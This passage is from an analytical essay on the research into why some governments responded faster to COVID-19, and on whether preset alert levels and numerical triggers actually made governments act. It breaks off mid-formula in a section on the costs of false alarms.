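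This shows that governments with SARS experience reacted more strongly as cases rose. The paper's results table does not include $\beta_3$, which is needed to tell whether they were also quicker when they had only a handful of cases. If $\beta_3$ is well below zero, these governments were slower at first and overtook the others later. The model also leaves out measures that governments took before their first confirmed case, which are the clearest kind of early action.

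Ru and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded Asia, but that check is weak because only three countries outside Asia had SARS deaths. The WHO counted more than 40 in Canada and one each in France and South Africa.

*How previous epidemics enable timelier COVID-19 responses* (Tsuei 2020) used calendar time instead, counting the days from 5 January 2020, when the WHO first alerted governments, to each government's first policy of various kinds. It classed a country as experienced if it had reported at least one case of SARS, MERS, Ebola or the 2009 swine flu. In the main analysis of 148 countries and territories, experienced governments adopted their first policy of any kind about 8 days sooner than the others, their first distancing measure about 6 days sooner, and their first travel measure about 10 days sooner.

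These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval around the 8 days runs from about 1 to 15. That result is no longer statistically significant when swine flu is excluded, though the results for distancing and travel measures remain significant. Tsuei also warns that experienced governments may have been quicker to report their policies to the WHO. Neither the number of past cases nor the years since the last epidemic made a detectable difference, though you would expect larger or more recent epidemics to have had a bigger effect if memory was the cause. The test of recency could use only 52 countries, so it might have missed a real effect.

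A third study, *Exploring the relationship between national governance indicators and speed of initial government response* (Nagasivam, Fryatt and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite. It compared 116 low- and middle-income countries, 17 of which had recorded at least one case of SARS or MERS. It used an index related to the stringency index that also counts testing, contact tracing and face coverings. A country counted as "quicker" if it scored at least 25 out of 100 within seven days of its first case or of 11 March, whichever came first. Closing the borders completely, cancelling all public events and running a national information campaign would together be enough to reach 25.

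Experience of SARS or MERS multiplied the odds of a quicker response by 0.19. A country with an otherwise even chance of a quicker response would therefore have a 16% chance, with an interval of 4% to 47%. The result was statistically significant in six of the nine versions of the analysis the researchers tried.

### How the clock changes the answer

The choice between calendar time and epidemic time can produce this kind of reversal by itself. Here are two invented countries:

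| | Country A, with SARS experience | Country B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 25 January | 14 March |
| Measures reach the required level | 5 February | 17 March |
| Days from 5 January to action | 31 | 72 |
| Days from first case or 11 March to action | 11 (slower) | 6 (quicker) |

Country A acted almost six weeks before Country B, as Tsuei's clock would show. But Country A is the slower one on the clock that Nagasivam and colleagues used, because its seven days ended on 1 February, when hardly any government had closed anything. Country B's seven days fell in mid-March, when most of the world was shutting down.

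This matters for SARS because many of the Asian countries that had SARS were also among the first to get COVID-19. The researchers adjusted for whether a country's first case came before 11 March, but a yes-or-no adjustment treats a first case on 23 January the same as one on 10 March. Ginzburg and colleagues took a better approach by reporting the timing of measures in 50 countries from both the hundredth case and 11 March.

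Counting from the first case can't be the whole explanation, because Ru and colleagues did the same and still found that experience with SARS helped. But they asked a different question. A government could fail to reach a score of 25 in its first week, when it had two or three cases, and then respond forcefully as soon as the number grew, which would fit both sets of results. Nagasivam and colleagues also suggest that experienced governments may have started with more targeted measures, and that people in some of these countries may have begun protecting themselves without being told to.

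The samples also differ. A study of low- and middle-income countries leaves out Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, so it provides little evidence about places where SARS or MERS led to new laws and agencies. Studies also often define "experience" very broadly. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19 mortality impact?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted Greece, Spain and Sweden as experienced because they had recorded cases of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola. A cabinet is unlikely to have learned much from an imported patient treated in one hospital.

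Memory of SARS probably made people pay attention sooner, and evidence based on calendar dates suggests it brought first measures forward by about a week. A week would matter a good deal in an epidemic that doubles every three days, but it is a small part of the gap between Taiwan's first costly measures in January and the mid-March closures elsewhere.

### Stronger states were not reliably faster

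Several studies of richer countries found that more effective governments acted later. Dimiter Toshkov, Brendan Carroll and Kutsal Yesilkagit modelled how quickly 31 European governments closed schools and ordered national lockdowns. Countries with less effective governments and lower social trust moved faster. The researchers suggested that a reputation for capacity had given the slower countries false confidence. Countries with a separate health ministry, or a health minister with medical training, also acted sooner.

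In a comparison of nearly every country, governments at a given stage of the epidemic closed schools later where a professional bureaucracy influenced decisions. The delay may have been deliberate. Health officials tend to prefer proportionate measures, and a capable state has alternatives to closing schools, such as testing and tracing. Ministers can also share the blame with official experts if things go wrong. In March 2020, Denmark's politicians wanted to act quickly and drastically, and clashed with health authorities who favoured a more gradual approach. So even in a country with an excellent civil service, schools can close early because ministers override its advice.

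Bel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on confidence in hospitals. When OECD countries first had at least two hard measures in place, they had anywhere from almost zero to 380 known cases per million people. A country that spent 10% more per person on health care typically had about 20% more known cases per million when it acted. On 10 March, the leaders of France and Spain publicly called their strong health systems the best preparation for the epidemic and still maintained that they did not need a lockdown.

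The Loop's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* reports that high-income countries generally locked down only after many cases, whereas low-income countries responded comparatively quickly. Rich countries tested more widely, which may exaggerate this difference.

In other studies, more effective governments responded faster. In the sample of low- and middle-income countries, Nagasivam and colleagues found that one extra point of government effectiveness, on a scale of about five points, went with 14 times the odds of a quick response (interval 4 to 52). Before they adjusted for other characteristics, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4, which chance could easily explain, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the effect appears only when comparing countries with the same political stability, because effective governments tend to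 be stable and stability went with slower responses.

*Governance in Crisis* (Abdel-Motaal and Chun, 2025) divided countries around the world into three groups by quality of governance and found that the best-governed group closed schools fastest after the first confirmed case. This is surprising because *Governance Indicators Explain Discrepancies in COVID-19 Data* found that well-governed countries detected and reported cases an average of 34 days earlier than badly governed ones. If every country had closed schools on the same day in March, the well-governed ones would have looked about a month slower. So differences in detection dates can't explain the result, but it conflicts with the pattern of school closures described above, and the three-way comparison doesn't by itself account for region or for what other countries were doing.

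Most of these findings could be reconciled if capacity speeds up a government's response only up to a point. A very weak government may be unable to organise a border closure or enforce a ban on gatherings. Once a government can do these things, extra capacity may give it more alternatives and more reason to think it can wait. Greater capacity would then speed up the response among poor countries and slow it down among rich ones. This is plausible, but it would need to be tested on a single sample that includes both groups and measures response time the same way for every country.

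### Democracy and party politics

The findings on democracy conflict in a similar way. Across nearly all countries, democracies closed schools sooner than autocracies at the same stage of the epidemic, perhaps because elected leaders feared that voters would blame them for deaths. But Toshkov and his co-authors found that freer European countries were slower. Nagasivam and colleagues found no link between quick responses and how much say citizens had in choosing their government. Democracy also had no significant effect when researchers measured speed by how steeply the stringency index rose.

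A worldwide sample compares democracies with dictatorships, while a European one mostly compares countries that all hold competitive elections, so a freer country there typically has more checks on the executive. Fear of voters could make democracies act faster than dictatorships, while checks and consultation make the freest democracies slower than other democracies. The results still give little support to the claim, common in 2020, that authoritarian governments generally acted faster.

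Comparing American states avoids some of these problems, because they share a federal government, a national media and a legal tradition. Christopher Adolph and colleagues dated five distancing measures in all 50 states and found that party was among the most important predictors of their timing. Republican governors, and governors of states with more Trump supporters, acted later than others facing similar outbreaks. This is good evidence that political loyalty can delay a response even among leaders with access to much the same federal advice.

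In Europe, Toshkov and his co-authors found that right-wing governments acted faster, so the American result isn't evidence that conservative governments are slow in general. It probably reflects the president's dismissive public statements in February and early March more than anything conservative parties have in common.

The studies disagree about federalism. Bel and colleagues found that federal countries in the OECD acted at lower case levels, but Toshkov and colleagues found that more centralised countries in Europe acted faster. Both samples include few federations, so the results depend largely on Germany, Switzerland and a handful of others.

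### Did governments copy one another?

The most consistent finding is that governments acted at about the same time. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues studied when OECD countries adopted measures such as school closures and bans on gatherings in early 2020. Earlier adoption by other countries, especially nearby ones, predicted a country's adoption better than its own circumstances, such as its number of cases. Stronger democracies were slower to act but responded more to what other countries did. The researchers interpreted the overall pattern as imitation by governments that were unsure when to act but could see what their neighbours had done.

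Bel and colleagues found something similar. They counted how many other countries had already imposed hard measures when a country confirmed its first case. Each additional one was associated with about 47% fewer known cases per million when that country acted. Each additional neighbour with confirmed cases was associated with about 25% fewer.

But governments may have been responding to the same events rather than copying each other. Neighbouring countries often received the virus from the same places, their ministers watched the same reports from Lombardy, and the WHO's announcement of 11 March reached them all at once. To separate the two explanations, a study would need cases where a neighbour acted for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, and these are rare.

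Even when governments did respond to each other, they may have been learning from evidence rather than imitating. New Zealand's prime minister cited Italy's case numbers when she announced a lockdown, which is different from locking down because Australia had. Learning would lead governments to act sooner when foreign hospitals were in trouble, while imitation would lead them to act sooner whenever foreign governments did, even without good reasons.

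Either process helps explain why so many governments acted in the same two weeks of March, even though their outbreaks were at very different stages. The first governments to act had few or no examples to follow, so neither process can explain why they acted.

### Preparedness scores

The Global Health Security Index was the best-known attempt to rate countries before the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on 140 questions in six areas, including preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

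Neither country acted early, and both had high death tolls. Two countries out of 195 could easily be exceptions, but the index also predicted timing poorly in the OECD. When Bel and colleagues replaced health spending with the index's score for health capacity, countries with higher scores tended to have more known cases when they acted. The association was weak, and testing could explain some of it, but there was no sign that well-prepared countries acted sooner.

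Later work has partly restored the index's credibility. Early studies relied on reported COVID-19 deaths, which made countries with good laboratories and death records look worse than they were. Rich countries also have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths instead and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores generally had lower mortality, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. Several members of the team had helped create the index, but their corrections were reasonable.

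These results are about deaths, so they don't show that a high score led to earlier action. The index mostly records what a country has, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. These can save lives once a government decides to use them, but they are weak evidence of how long it will take to decide.

### Few independent countries and unreliable case counts

The number of countries in these studies exaggerates how much evidence they contain. If neighbours copied each other or faced the same conditions, their decisions were partly the same observation repeated. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. With $n$ countries in regions of $m$ countries each, and a correlation $\rho$ between countries in the same region, the effective number of independent observations for a factor that a whole region shares is

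$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 140 countries in ten regions of 14 and a correlation of 0.5, there are only about 19.

SARS experience largely follows regional lines. Seven of the ten places outside mainland China with SARS deaths are in East or Southeast Asia. Within Asia, *Effective COVID-19 Control* found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore acted most quickly at the start. SARS had killed people in all four, which supports the idea that experience helped, but all four also had close links with China that gave them good reason to worry in January. Tsuei adjusted for region but did not allow for correlated errors between neighbours, so the published figures probably understate the uncertainty.

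Small samples cause another problem when researchers test many explanations. Bel and colleagues considered 13 characteristics of 36 countries. Even if none of the 13 had any effect, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. Their results for health spending, trade, tourism and earlier lockdowns are too strong to dismiss on these grounds.

Unreported cases are a bigger problem for any study that uses epidemic time. Li and Wang (2026), in *Party capacity, state capacity, and pandemic governance*, cite research suggesting that some African countries may have had 100 infections for every confirmed one. Suppose one country detects a tenth of its infections and another detects a hundredth, and both close their schools at 10,000 infections. The first then has 1,000 confirmed cases and the second has 100. With a three-day doubling time, the second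 country appears to have acted ten days earlier in its epidemic than the first. Since poorer countries usually tested less, this error makes them look quicker to act, relative to rich countries, than they were.

### Supported, disputed and unsupported factors

| Factor | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments had already acted | Supported | Two studies of OECD countries agree, though shared news could explain part of it |
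| Confidence in hospitals delayed action | Supported for rich countries | Higher health spending went with later action, but richer countries also found more of their cases |
| Party of the state governor | Supported for the United States only | Republican governors acted later than others facing similar outbreaks |
| Experience of an epidemic drew public attention | Supported | People searched for the virus more in January 2020 where SARS had killed |
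| Experience of an epidemic sped up government action | Disputed | About a week sooner by the calendar, but slower in one study that counted from the first case |
| Effective government | Disputed | Faster among poorer countries, slower in Europe, and conflicting results worldwide |
| Democracy | Disputed | Faster school closures worldwide, but slower responses in the freest European countries |
| Federal structure | Disputed | Faster in the OECD, slower in Europe, with very few federations in either sample |
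| Left-wing or right-wing government | Unsupported as a general rule | The direction changes between Europe and the United States |
| How recent the last epidemic was | Unsupported | No detectable effect, but in a small sample |
| High preparedness score | Unsupported | Linked to lower mortality in later work, but not to earlier action |

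## Did triggers agreed in advance make governments act?

Some governments had decided before 2020 when they would step up their response to an outbreak, and others set numerical triggers during the pandemic. These triggers reliably led to easy steps, such as forming a task force. When the planned response was to close shops or schools, leaders often changed the trigger or ignored it, unless a law required them to act.

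### Alert scales written before 2020

Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had alert scales before COVID-19. Officials decided when to raise the alert level mostly by assessing the risk, and only the second of South Korea's four levels had a simple count attached.

Hong Kong acted first, setting its response to "Serious", the middle of three levels, on 4 January 2020. This was the day before the WHO alerted all governments, and Hong Kong had no known cases. Its plans for Ebola, influenza and MERS already used the same three levels (Alert, Serious and Emergency), according to *Ebola contingency plan unveiled* (2014). But each plan covered a particular disease, and none covered an unexplained pneumonia. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2020) reports that officials quickly put together a new plan based largely on the old ones. The government launched this plan and activated the Serious level on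 the same day, according to its press release, *Government launches Preparedness and Response Plan for Novel Infectious Disease* (2020). Hong Kong therefore had a ready-made response structure, but no trigger that obliged it to respond to this disease.

Hong Kong officials chose the level by judging the risk. The influenza plan had once tied each level to a scenario, but Avian Flu Diary (2012) reports that Hong Kong switched that year to a graded assessment of factors such as the disease's transmissibility, its severity, and the recommendations of international health authorities. Activating the Serious level quickly led to government action. Public hospitals activated their own Serious level the same day, and a cross-government steering committee met on 6 January.

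Hong Kong's government moved to Emergency, its top alert level, on 25 January, when the city had about five known cases. It also kept schools shut after the Lunar New Year holiday. Closing the land border with mainland China remained a political choice, and Chief Executive Carrie Lam resisted it. On 3 February, thousands of hospital workers went on strike to demand a closure. Lam then shut most of the remaining crossings, and compulsory quarantine for arrivals from the mainland began on 8 February, two weeks after the Emergency alert.

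Singapore's scale is called DORSCON, short for Disease Outbreak Response System Condition, and runs from Green through Yellow and Orange to Red. An early version tied its colours to the WHO's influenza phases. The health ministry's *Pandemic Readiness and Response Plan for Influenza and Other Acute Respiratory Diseases* (2014) based the colour on the expected impact on public health. The ministry recommended a colour, and two committees, one of senior officials and one of ministers, had to endorse it. At Yellow, a crisis group for health had to start managing the outbreak daily. Most of the disruptive measures were optional. Officials could cancel mass events at Red, for instance, and would close schools only "if necessary".

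Singapore moved from Yellow to Orange on 7 February, when it had 33 known cases. The health ministry explained in *Risk assessment raised to DORSCON Orange* (2020) that it had found a few local cases with no link to China or to earlier patients. Unlinked cases are a better signal than a raw count because they show that contact tracers have missed at least one chain of infection. The signal only works in a country that investigates every case. The plan would have allowed an earlier move, since one of its examples for Orange was a SARS-like virus spreading overseas.

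Many of the measures at Orange were advice. The government urged organisers to cancel large events and employers to have staff check their temperature twice a day, though it did suspend activities between schools. The colours helped the government organise itself and inform the public, but its most important measures did not follow them. *COVID 19 Crisis Management* (Low, 2020) reports that Singapore began refusing visitors who had recently been to China after six tourists tested positive in late January. Singapore was then at Yellow, and the plan anticipated only minimal disruption at that level, such as border screening. In April it closed schools and most workplaces, which the plan associated with Red, but it stayed at Orange.

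Singapore's law had too few steps as well. Ong Ye Kung (2023), the health minister, told parliament that the law recognised only peacetime and a public health emergency. Emergency powers, which included curfews, were too blunt for the government's purposes, so parliament passed a temporary law instead. Ong proposed four legal tiers to replace the colours, and Singapore amended the law in 2024. In July 2025 its new health agency replaced the 2014 plan with a framework of measures that officials can combine to suit the disease. The agency said in *CDA introduces the Singapore Pandemic Preparedness and Response Framework* (2025) that the old prescribed responses had worked well for familiar diseases, but that the country also needed to prepare for unknown ones.

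South Korea came closest to an automatic trigger. *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea* (Lee and Ki, 2015) explains that, under the country's MERS guidelines, the disease control agency was to raise the alert from the first level to the second and set up a task force when it confirmed the first case. The agency did both on 20 May 2015, the day it confirmed the case. *National Infectious Disease Alert Level Raised from BLUE to YELLOW* (2018) records that it also raised the alert after a single MERS case in 2018, following a risk assessment meeting. It raised the alert again on 20 January 2020 for the first COVID-19 case.

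In 2015, investigators acted on time but followed guidelines that defined close contacts too narrowly. Only people who had touched a patient or spent more than an hour within two metres of one counted. Investigators quarantined 16 medical staff on that basis, but a doctor who had seen the first patient for less than five minutes then turned out to be infected. By the time investigators dropped the one-hour rule, the virus was spreading through hospitals.

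The higher levels involved more judgement. South Korea moved to the third level on 27 January 2020, with four known cases, and put the health minister in charge of a new headquarters. *National Disaster Management System* (Kim and Ashihara, 2020) reports that known cases rose from 31 on 18 February to 104 on 20 February. The next day, ministers considered moving to the fourth and highest level but decided against it. Kim Heung-soon of the newspaper Asia Economy reported that the health minister, Park Neung-hoo, had an objective criterion for nationwide spread, which was patients in several regions with no known source of infection. Park argued that this outbreak was mostly within specific groups and that most cases were mild. The government still promised to respond as if the alert were at its highest level.

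President Moon Jae-in raised South Korea's virus alert to its highest level on 23 February, when there were 602 cases. According to *S. Korea raises virus alert to highest as COVID-19 cases soar*, a report by the Chinese news site SHINE, this level allowed the government to ban group activities and close schools. It did not require either measure. The two-day delay probably did little harm, because testing and tracing were already expanding, but it shows that moving to the top level depended on whether ministers thought it was time.

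The most automatic part of the response in all three places was administrative, but it was still valuable. Hong Kong's steering committee met on 6 January, and Singapore had a task force of ministers the day before its first case. By contrast, Britain's prime minister did not chair his crisis committee until March, and the Trump administration had never formally adopted the colour-coded American playbook.

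### Numerical triggers set during the pandemic

Germany's triggers used the seven-day incidence, the number of new confirmed cases per 100,000 residents in the past week. In May 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed that any district above 50 would have to restrict public life again. They chose 50 because they thought local health offices could trace contacts up to about that level.

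An early test came in June, when more than 1,500 workers at a meat plant in the district of Gütersloh caught the virus. The state government waited about a week to order a lockdown while it checked whether the virus had spread beyond the workforce. In July a court suspended an extension of the restrictions because they covered the whole district, including towns with hardly any cases.

The threshold rose as pressure to reopen grew. On 10 February 2021, Merkel and the state leaders agreed that shops could reopen once incidence was stable at 35. Three weeks later, with national incidence in the sixties, they allowed limited shopping at up to 100. They also added an "emergency brake", under which closures would return wherever incidence exceeded 100 for three days in a row.

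The national figure passed 100 on about 21 March. But the brake was a political agreement, so each state had to write it into its own rules. Brandenburg first set its threshold at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts keep shops open for customers with a negative test, and Berlin also relied on testing instead of closures. Merkel criticised the states on television but could not overrule them.

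Parliament then changed the law. From 24 April, any district above 100 for three days in a row had to impose contact limits, a night-time curfew and closures two days later. Schools had to switch to remote teaching above 165. The national public health agency published the figures, and the measures took effect without any further decision by a minister or local official. They ended after five working days below the threshold. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions that November.

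This is the best evidence that making a trigger binding changes what governments do, because the country and the threshold stayed the same and the two versions were only a few weeks apart. States that had avoided closures in March could not avoid them in late April. It is weaker evidence that the law reduced infections. The national incidence peaked at about 170 within days of the law taking effect. Infections take a week or more to show up in the figures, so they must have started falling before the law took effect, probably because of vaccination, warmer weather and local measures. The law also came about five weeks after the national incidence had passed 100.

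New York City had a simpler rule. When Mayor Bill de Blasio reopened schools in autumn 2020, he promised to close them all if the city's seven-day average rate of positive coronavirus tests reached 3%. The city reached 3% on 18 November, and schools closed the next day to about 300,000 children who had been attending in person.

The city closed its schools as promised, but many people thought the result was absurd. Random testing inside schools was finding the virus in only about 0.2% of people, while restaurants and gyms, which the state government regulated, remained open indoors. The state calculated the city's rate at 2.5%, below the 3% threshold. On 29 November, 11 days after the rule was first used, de Blasio dropped it. Primary schools reopened on 7 December with weekly testing, although the citywide rate was still above 3%.

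South Korea twice avoided imposing its strictest distancing level. Under its three-level system from June 2020, the threshold for Level 3 was a two-week average of 100 to 200 new local cases a day, together with rapid growth. When daily cases passed 400 in August, the government created "Level 2.5" for the Seoul area instead. In November it adopted a five-level system that included Level 2.5 and raised the threshold for Level 3 to a weekly average of 800 to 1,000 cases a day. The average passed 800 in mid-December, but the government again held back because it worried about the damage to small businesses. It instead banned private gatherings of five or more people and closed ski resorts.

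### Calculating a trigger for Austin

Most of these thresholds were round numbers that politicians had negotiated. Daniel Duque and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to calculate one, and described their method in 2020 in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. Their signal was the number of new COVID-19 patients admitted to the area's hospitals each day, averaged over a week. Admissions lag behind infections, but they depend much less on how many people get tested than case counts do.

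The method starts with a model of how the virus spreads among people of different ages and levels of medical risk. The researchers choose a possible trigger, such as 50 admissions a day, and simulate the epidemic many times with random variation. In each run, a lockdown begins when admissions reach the trigger and ends when they have fallen far enough. They record how many days the city spends locked down and whether its hospitals run out of room, then repeat the process for other triggers. If $\tau$ is the trigger, $D(\tau)$ the days of lockdown, $H_t(\tau)$ the number of hospital patients on day $t$, and $K$ the hospitals' capacity, the aim is to

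$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}[D(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\max_t H_t(\tau) > K\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small acceptable risk. A low trigger protects the hospitals but causes unnecessary lockdowns, and a high one saves days of lockdown until the risk of running out of beds becomes too great. The best trigger is the one with the fewest expected days of lockdown among those that are safe enough.

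If relaxing distancing raised the risk of infection sixfold, the best strategy for Austin involved 135 days of lockdown and an expected 2,929 deaths by September 2021. The calculation depends heavily on such assumptions, but it makes the trade-off between lockdown and deaths explicit, and researchers can update the trigger when they learn that the virus spreads faster or that patients stay in hospital longer. In a 2021 follow-up, Haoxiang Yang and colleagues tested other cities' and countries' rules in the same kind of model. They found that under France's thresholds, which were based on how full intensive care units were, restrictions started too late or lasted too long.

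Austin based a five-stage alert system on this work in May 2020. The signal was good and the trigger level was carefully chosen, but the city lacked the authority to impose the lockdowns in the model because the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, had already issued a reopening order that overrode stricter local rules. When Austin moved to the top stage in December, with admissions above 50 a day, most of the measures were recommendations. Local leaders did order restaurants to stop late-night dine-in service over the New Year weekend, but the state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January 2021.

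### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank created a financial trigger to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. It sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through contracts with investors. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank designed the scheme after the West African Ebola epidemic, when most aid arrived months late.

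For a coronavirus, the main conditions were roughly as follows:

- at least 84 days had passed since the start of the outbreak
- it had killed at least 250 people in the countries that counted towards the trigger
- it had killed at least 20 people in a second country
- cases were still growing fast enough in the poorer countries to pass a statistical test

All of the conditions had to hold. If condition $i$ is first met on day $t_i$ and stays met, the payment falls due on day

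$$t = \max(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k),$$

so an extra condition can delay a payment but never bring it forward. China alone had passed 250 deaths by early February 2020, but the 84 days did not end until 24 March. The outbreak then failed the growth test at the first check. The firm that checked the conditions announced in mid-April that the outbreak had met them all, more than a month after the WHO had called it a pandemic. The scheme paid out $196 million to 64 countries.

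This payment was automatic, so ministers could not delay it. It was late because of the conditions that the World Bank and the investors had written into the trigger. Each condition made investors less likely to lose money on an outbreak that soon faded, which made the bonds easier to sell. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, criticised the conditions in *Nature* in 2019. By then an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed about 2,000 people, but the bonds had not paid out because the outbreak had not killed 20 people in a second country. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

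### Which triggers led to action?

| Trigger | Signal and level | Automatic? | When reached | Response carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Emergency level | Officials' assessment of the risk | No | 25 January 2020 | Partly; most border closures came after a strike |
| Singapore, Orange | Assessment of the risk, raised after unlinked local cases | No | 7 February 2020 | Yes, but much of it was advice |
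| South Korea, second alert level | First confirmed case | Nearly | 20 January 2020 | Yes, the same day |
| South Korea, top alert level | Assessment of whether spread was nationwide | No | Considered on 21 February 2020, declared on 23 February | Yes, after two days |
| Germany, agreement between leaders | Incidence above 100 for three days | No, states had to apply it | Nationally, around 21 March 2021 | Only in some states |
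| Germany, federal law | Incidence above 100 for three days | Yes | From 24 April 2021 | Yes |
| New York City schools | 3% of tests positive | No, it rested on the mayor's promise | 18 November 2020 | Yes, the next day |
| South Korea, distancing Level 3 | Weekly average of 800 to 1,000 cases a day | No | Mid-December 2020 | No; the government chose milder measures |
| Austin, top stage | 50 hospital admissions a day | No | December 2020 | Mostly advice; a court blocked one order |
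| Pandemic bonds | Time, deaths, spread and growth | Yes | Mid-April 2020 | Yes |

A precise number did little by itself. South Korea had one for Level 3 and did not act on it, while Hong Kong closed schools without one. How disruptive the response would be mattered more. Governments followed triggers readily when the response was a meeting or a task force, and hesitated when it would close businesses. Where a disruptive or expensive response was certain to follow, as in Germany from late April and with the bonds, a law or a contract required it. The exception is de Blasio's promise, which was enough by itself to close the schools once, perhaps because it was public, specific and easy to check, and breaking it on the day would have been embarrassing.

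### The case for thermostatic institutions

*Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that countries need "thermostatic" institutions. Just as a thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep a room at a steady temperature, these institutions have a lasting goal, such as saving lives, and change their measures when conditions change. They must also withstand short-term political pressure. One of the paper's examples is American law on endangered species. Once officials list a species, a federal agency has to produce a plan to keep it viable. When this requirement led to limits on logging, the timber industry was unable to dismantle it.

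They think such institutions helped in the first weeks of COVID-19. Singapore had a command structure left over from SARS, and South Korea had protocols and a more independent disease control agency after MERS. Both countries could quickly change their rules on testing, travel and quarantine. Britain, by contrast, had not settled what its scientific advisers should aim for or how to weigh health against the economy, and the United States created a coordinated command structure only after the virus was already spreading widely. When leaders have to agree on their goals during an emergency, they have less time to act.

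This fits how quickly administrators acted under the Asian alert scales, but Auld and colleagues' evidence is a correlation across a few countries whose results they already knew. It can't separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of memories of SARS and MERS. The institutions were also less automatic than the word "thermostat" suggests, since Singapore's ministers endorsed each colour and South Korea's debated whether to raise the alert. Central banks, another of the paper's examples, are a closer comparison than a thermostat. They have a fixed goal, such as stable prices, and are protected from political interference, but their officials decide each change in interest rates rather than following a formula.

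A more basic problem with crediting triggers for early action is that governments willing to act may also be the ones that write triggers. Hong Kong's government launched its plan and activated the second level on the same day because it was already worried. Its officials might have called the same meetings without the plan. To measure what a trigger adds, you would want to see it make officials act when they did not want to.

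Germany's federal law comes closest to that test, because it forced closures in states whose leaders had avoided them. But a majority in parliament had to be worried enough to pass it, and nothing similar bound a whole national government against its will. South Korea and the German states avoided their thresholds only weeks after agreeing to them, which shows that setting a trigger doesn't guarantee a government will be willing to follow it later. None of the table's numerical triggers for closing schools or businesses existed when governments made their first decisions in January and February 2020, so they are little direct evidence of whether a binding number would have led to earlier closures then.

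### When should a government ignore the number?

The number a trigger relies on can change even when the danger does not. Suppose a city carries out 100,000 tests in a week and 3,000 are positive, a rate of 3%. The next week, those figures are the same, but employers also test 50,000 people who feel well, and 250 are positive. The overall rate drops to about 2.2%, although as many sick people have the virus as before. A rule like New York's would let schools reopen, then close them again if the extra testing stopped.

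The link between the signal and the harm can also weaken. Once most older Germans had been vaccinated, an incidence of 100 meant far fewer people in hospital than it had in early 2021. That autumn, Germany made hospital admissions its main signal. This fixed the problem, but hospitals reported many admissions late, so the latest published figures were consistently too low.

South Korea's decision in December 2020 shows discretion working. Daily cases peaked at about 1,240 on 25 December and fell below 500 in January without Level 3. The ban on small gatherings targeted the way the virus was spreading that month and did less damage than closing most businesses would have. The government took a serious risk, though, because it could not know in mid-December that cases were about to peak.

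Discretion worked less well in Ontario, Canada, which introduced a colour-coded scale based on infection rates in autumn 2020. Auld and colleagues report that some of the scale's thresholds were four times as high as the province's public health agency had recommended. The government defended them as a balance between health and the economy, without any new evidence about the virus. It lowered the thresholds within two weeks, after public criticism and a rise in cases.

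These cases differ in why governments overrode the number. New York had evidence that the citywide rate was a poor guide to the risk in its schools, and vaccination had changed what Germany's incidence meant. Those are reasons to replace a signal. In March 2021, however, the German states had no comparable evidence that an incidence of 100 had become less dangerous. A more contagious variant was spreading, and most people were still unvaccinated. Some leaders hoped that rapid tests would make open shops safe, but the national incidence rose by more than half over the next month.

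## What does a false alarm cost, and does readiness last?

A trigger set low enough to catch an epidemic early will sometimes go off for an outbreak that fades away. How many of these false alarms a government should accept depends on what acting costs and what it would prevent. Suppose the measures cost $C$ whether or not the threat is real, and avert a loss of $L$ if it is. If the threat has probability $p$, acting is worthwhile when

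$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when to issue warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. When six villagers run to help the shepherd boy, each loses an hour's work worth 10 dollars, for a total of 60 dollars. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth 200 dollars each, for a total of about 600 dollars. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The villagers would be better off answering his warnings than ignoring them even if up to nine in ten were false.

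In the rule, $L$ is only the part of the harm that the measures prevent. A lockdown that prevents half the deaths therefore needs twice the probability to justify it as one that prevents them all. Cheap steps need much less. Here is an invented example, in which each step's benefit is what it adds to the steps above it:

| Step | Cost | Loss averted if the threat is real | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
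| Order tests and hire contact tracers | £0.2 billion | £10 billion | 2% |
| Close the border to affected regions | £2 billion | £20 billion | 10% |
| Lock down | £20 billion | £80 billion | 25% |

A government that puts the risk at 5% should order the tests and leave the border open. The tests are worth more than the table suggests, because their results may raise the estimate above 25% or lower it to almost zero.

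The basic rule assumes that the choice is now or never. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends it to decisions that can be delayed. Whether to wait then depends on the benefit of deciding early and how quickly the forecasts improve.

False alarms can also make people less willing to respond next time. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that a larger share of people heed warnings when warnings are more selective. In their simplest version, where precautions cost almost nothing, this raises the best probability threshold for issuing a warning from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But they assumed how people would react, and noted that the real relationship is poorly understood. In their model, raising the threshold gains little when the danger is rare and the public is very intolerant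 of false alarms.

A simpler way to include lost credibility is to add a cost $K$ that the government pays only if the alarm is false. The rule becomes

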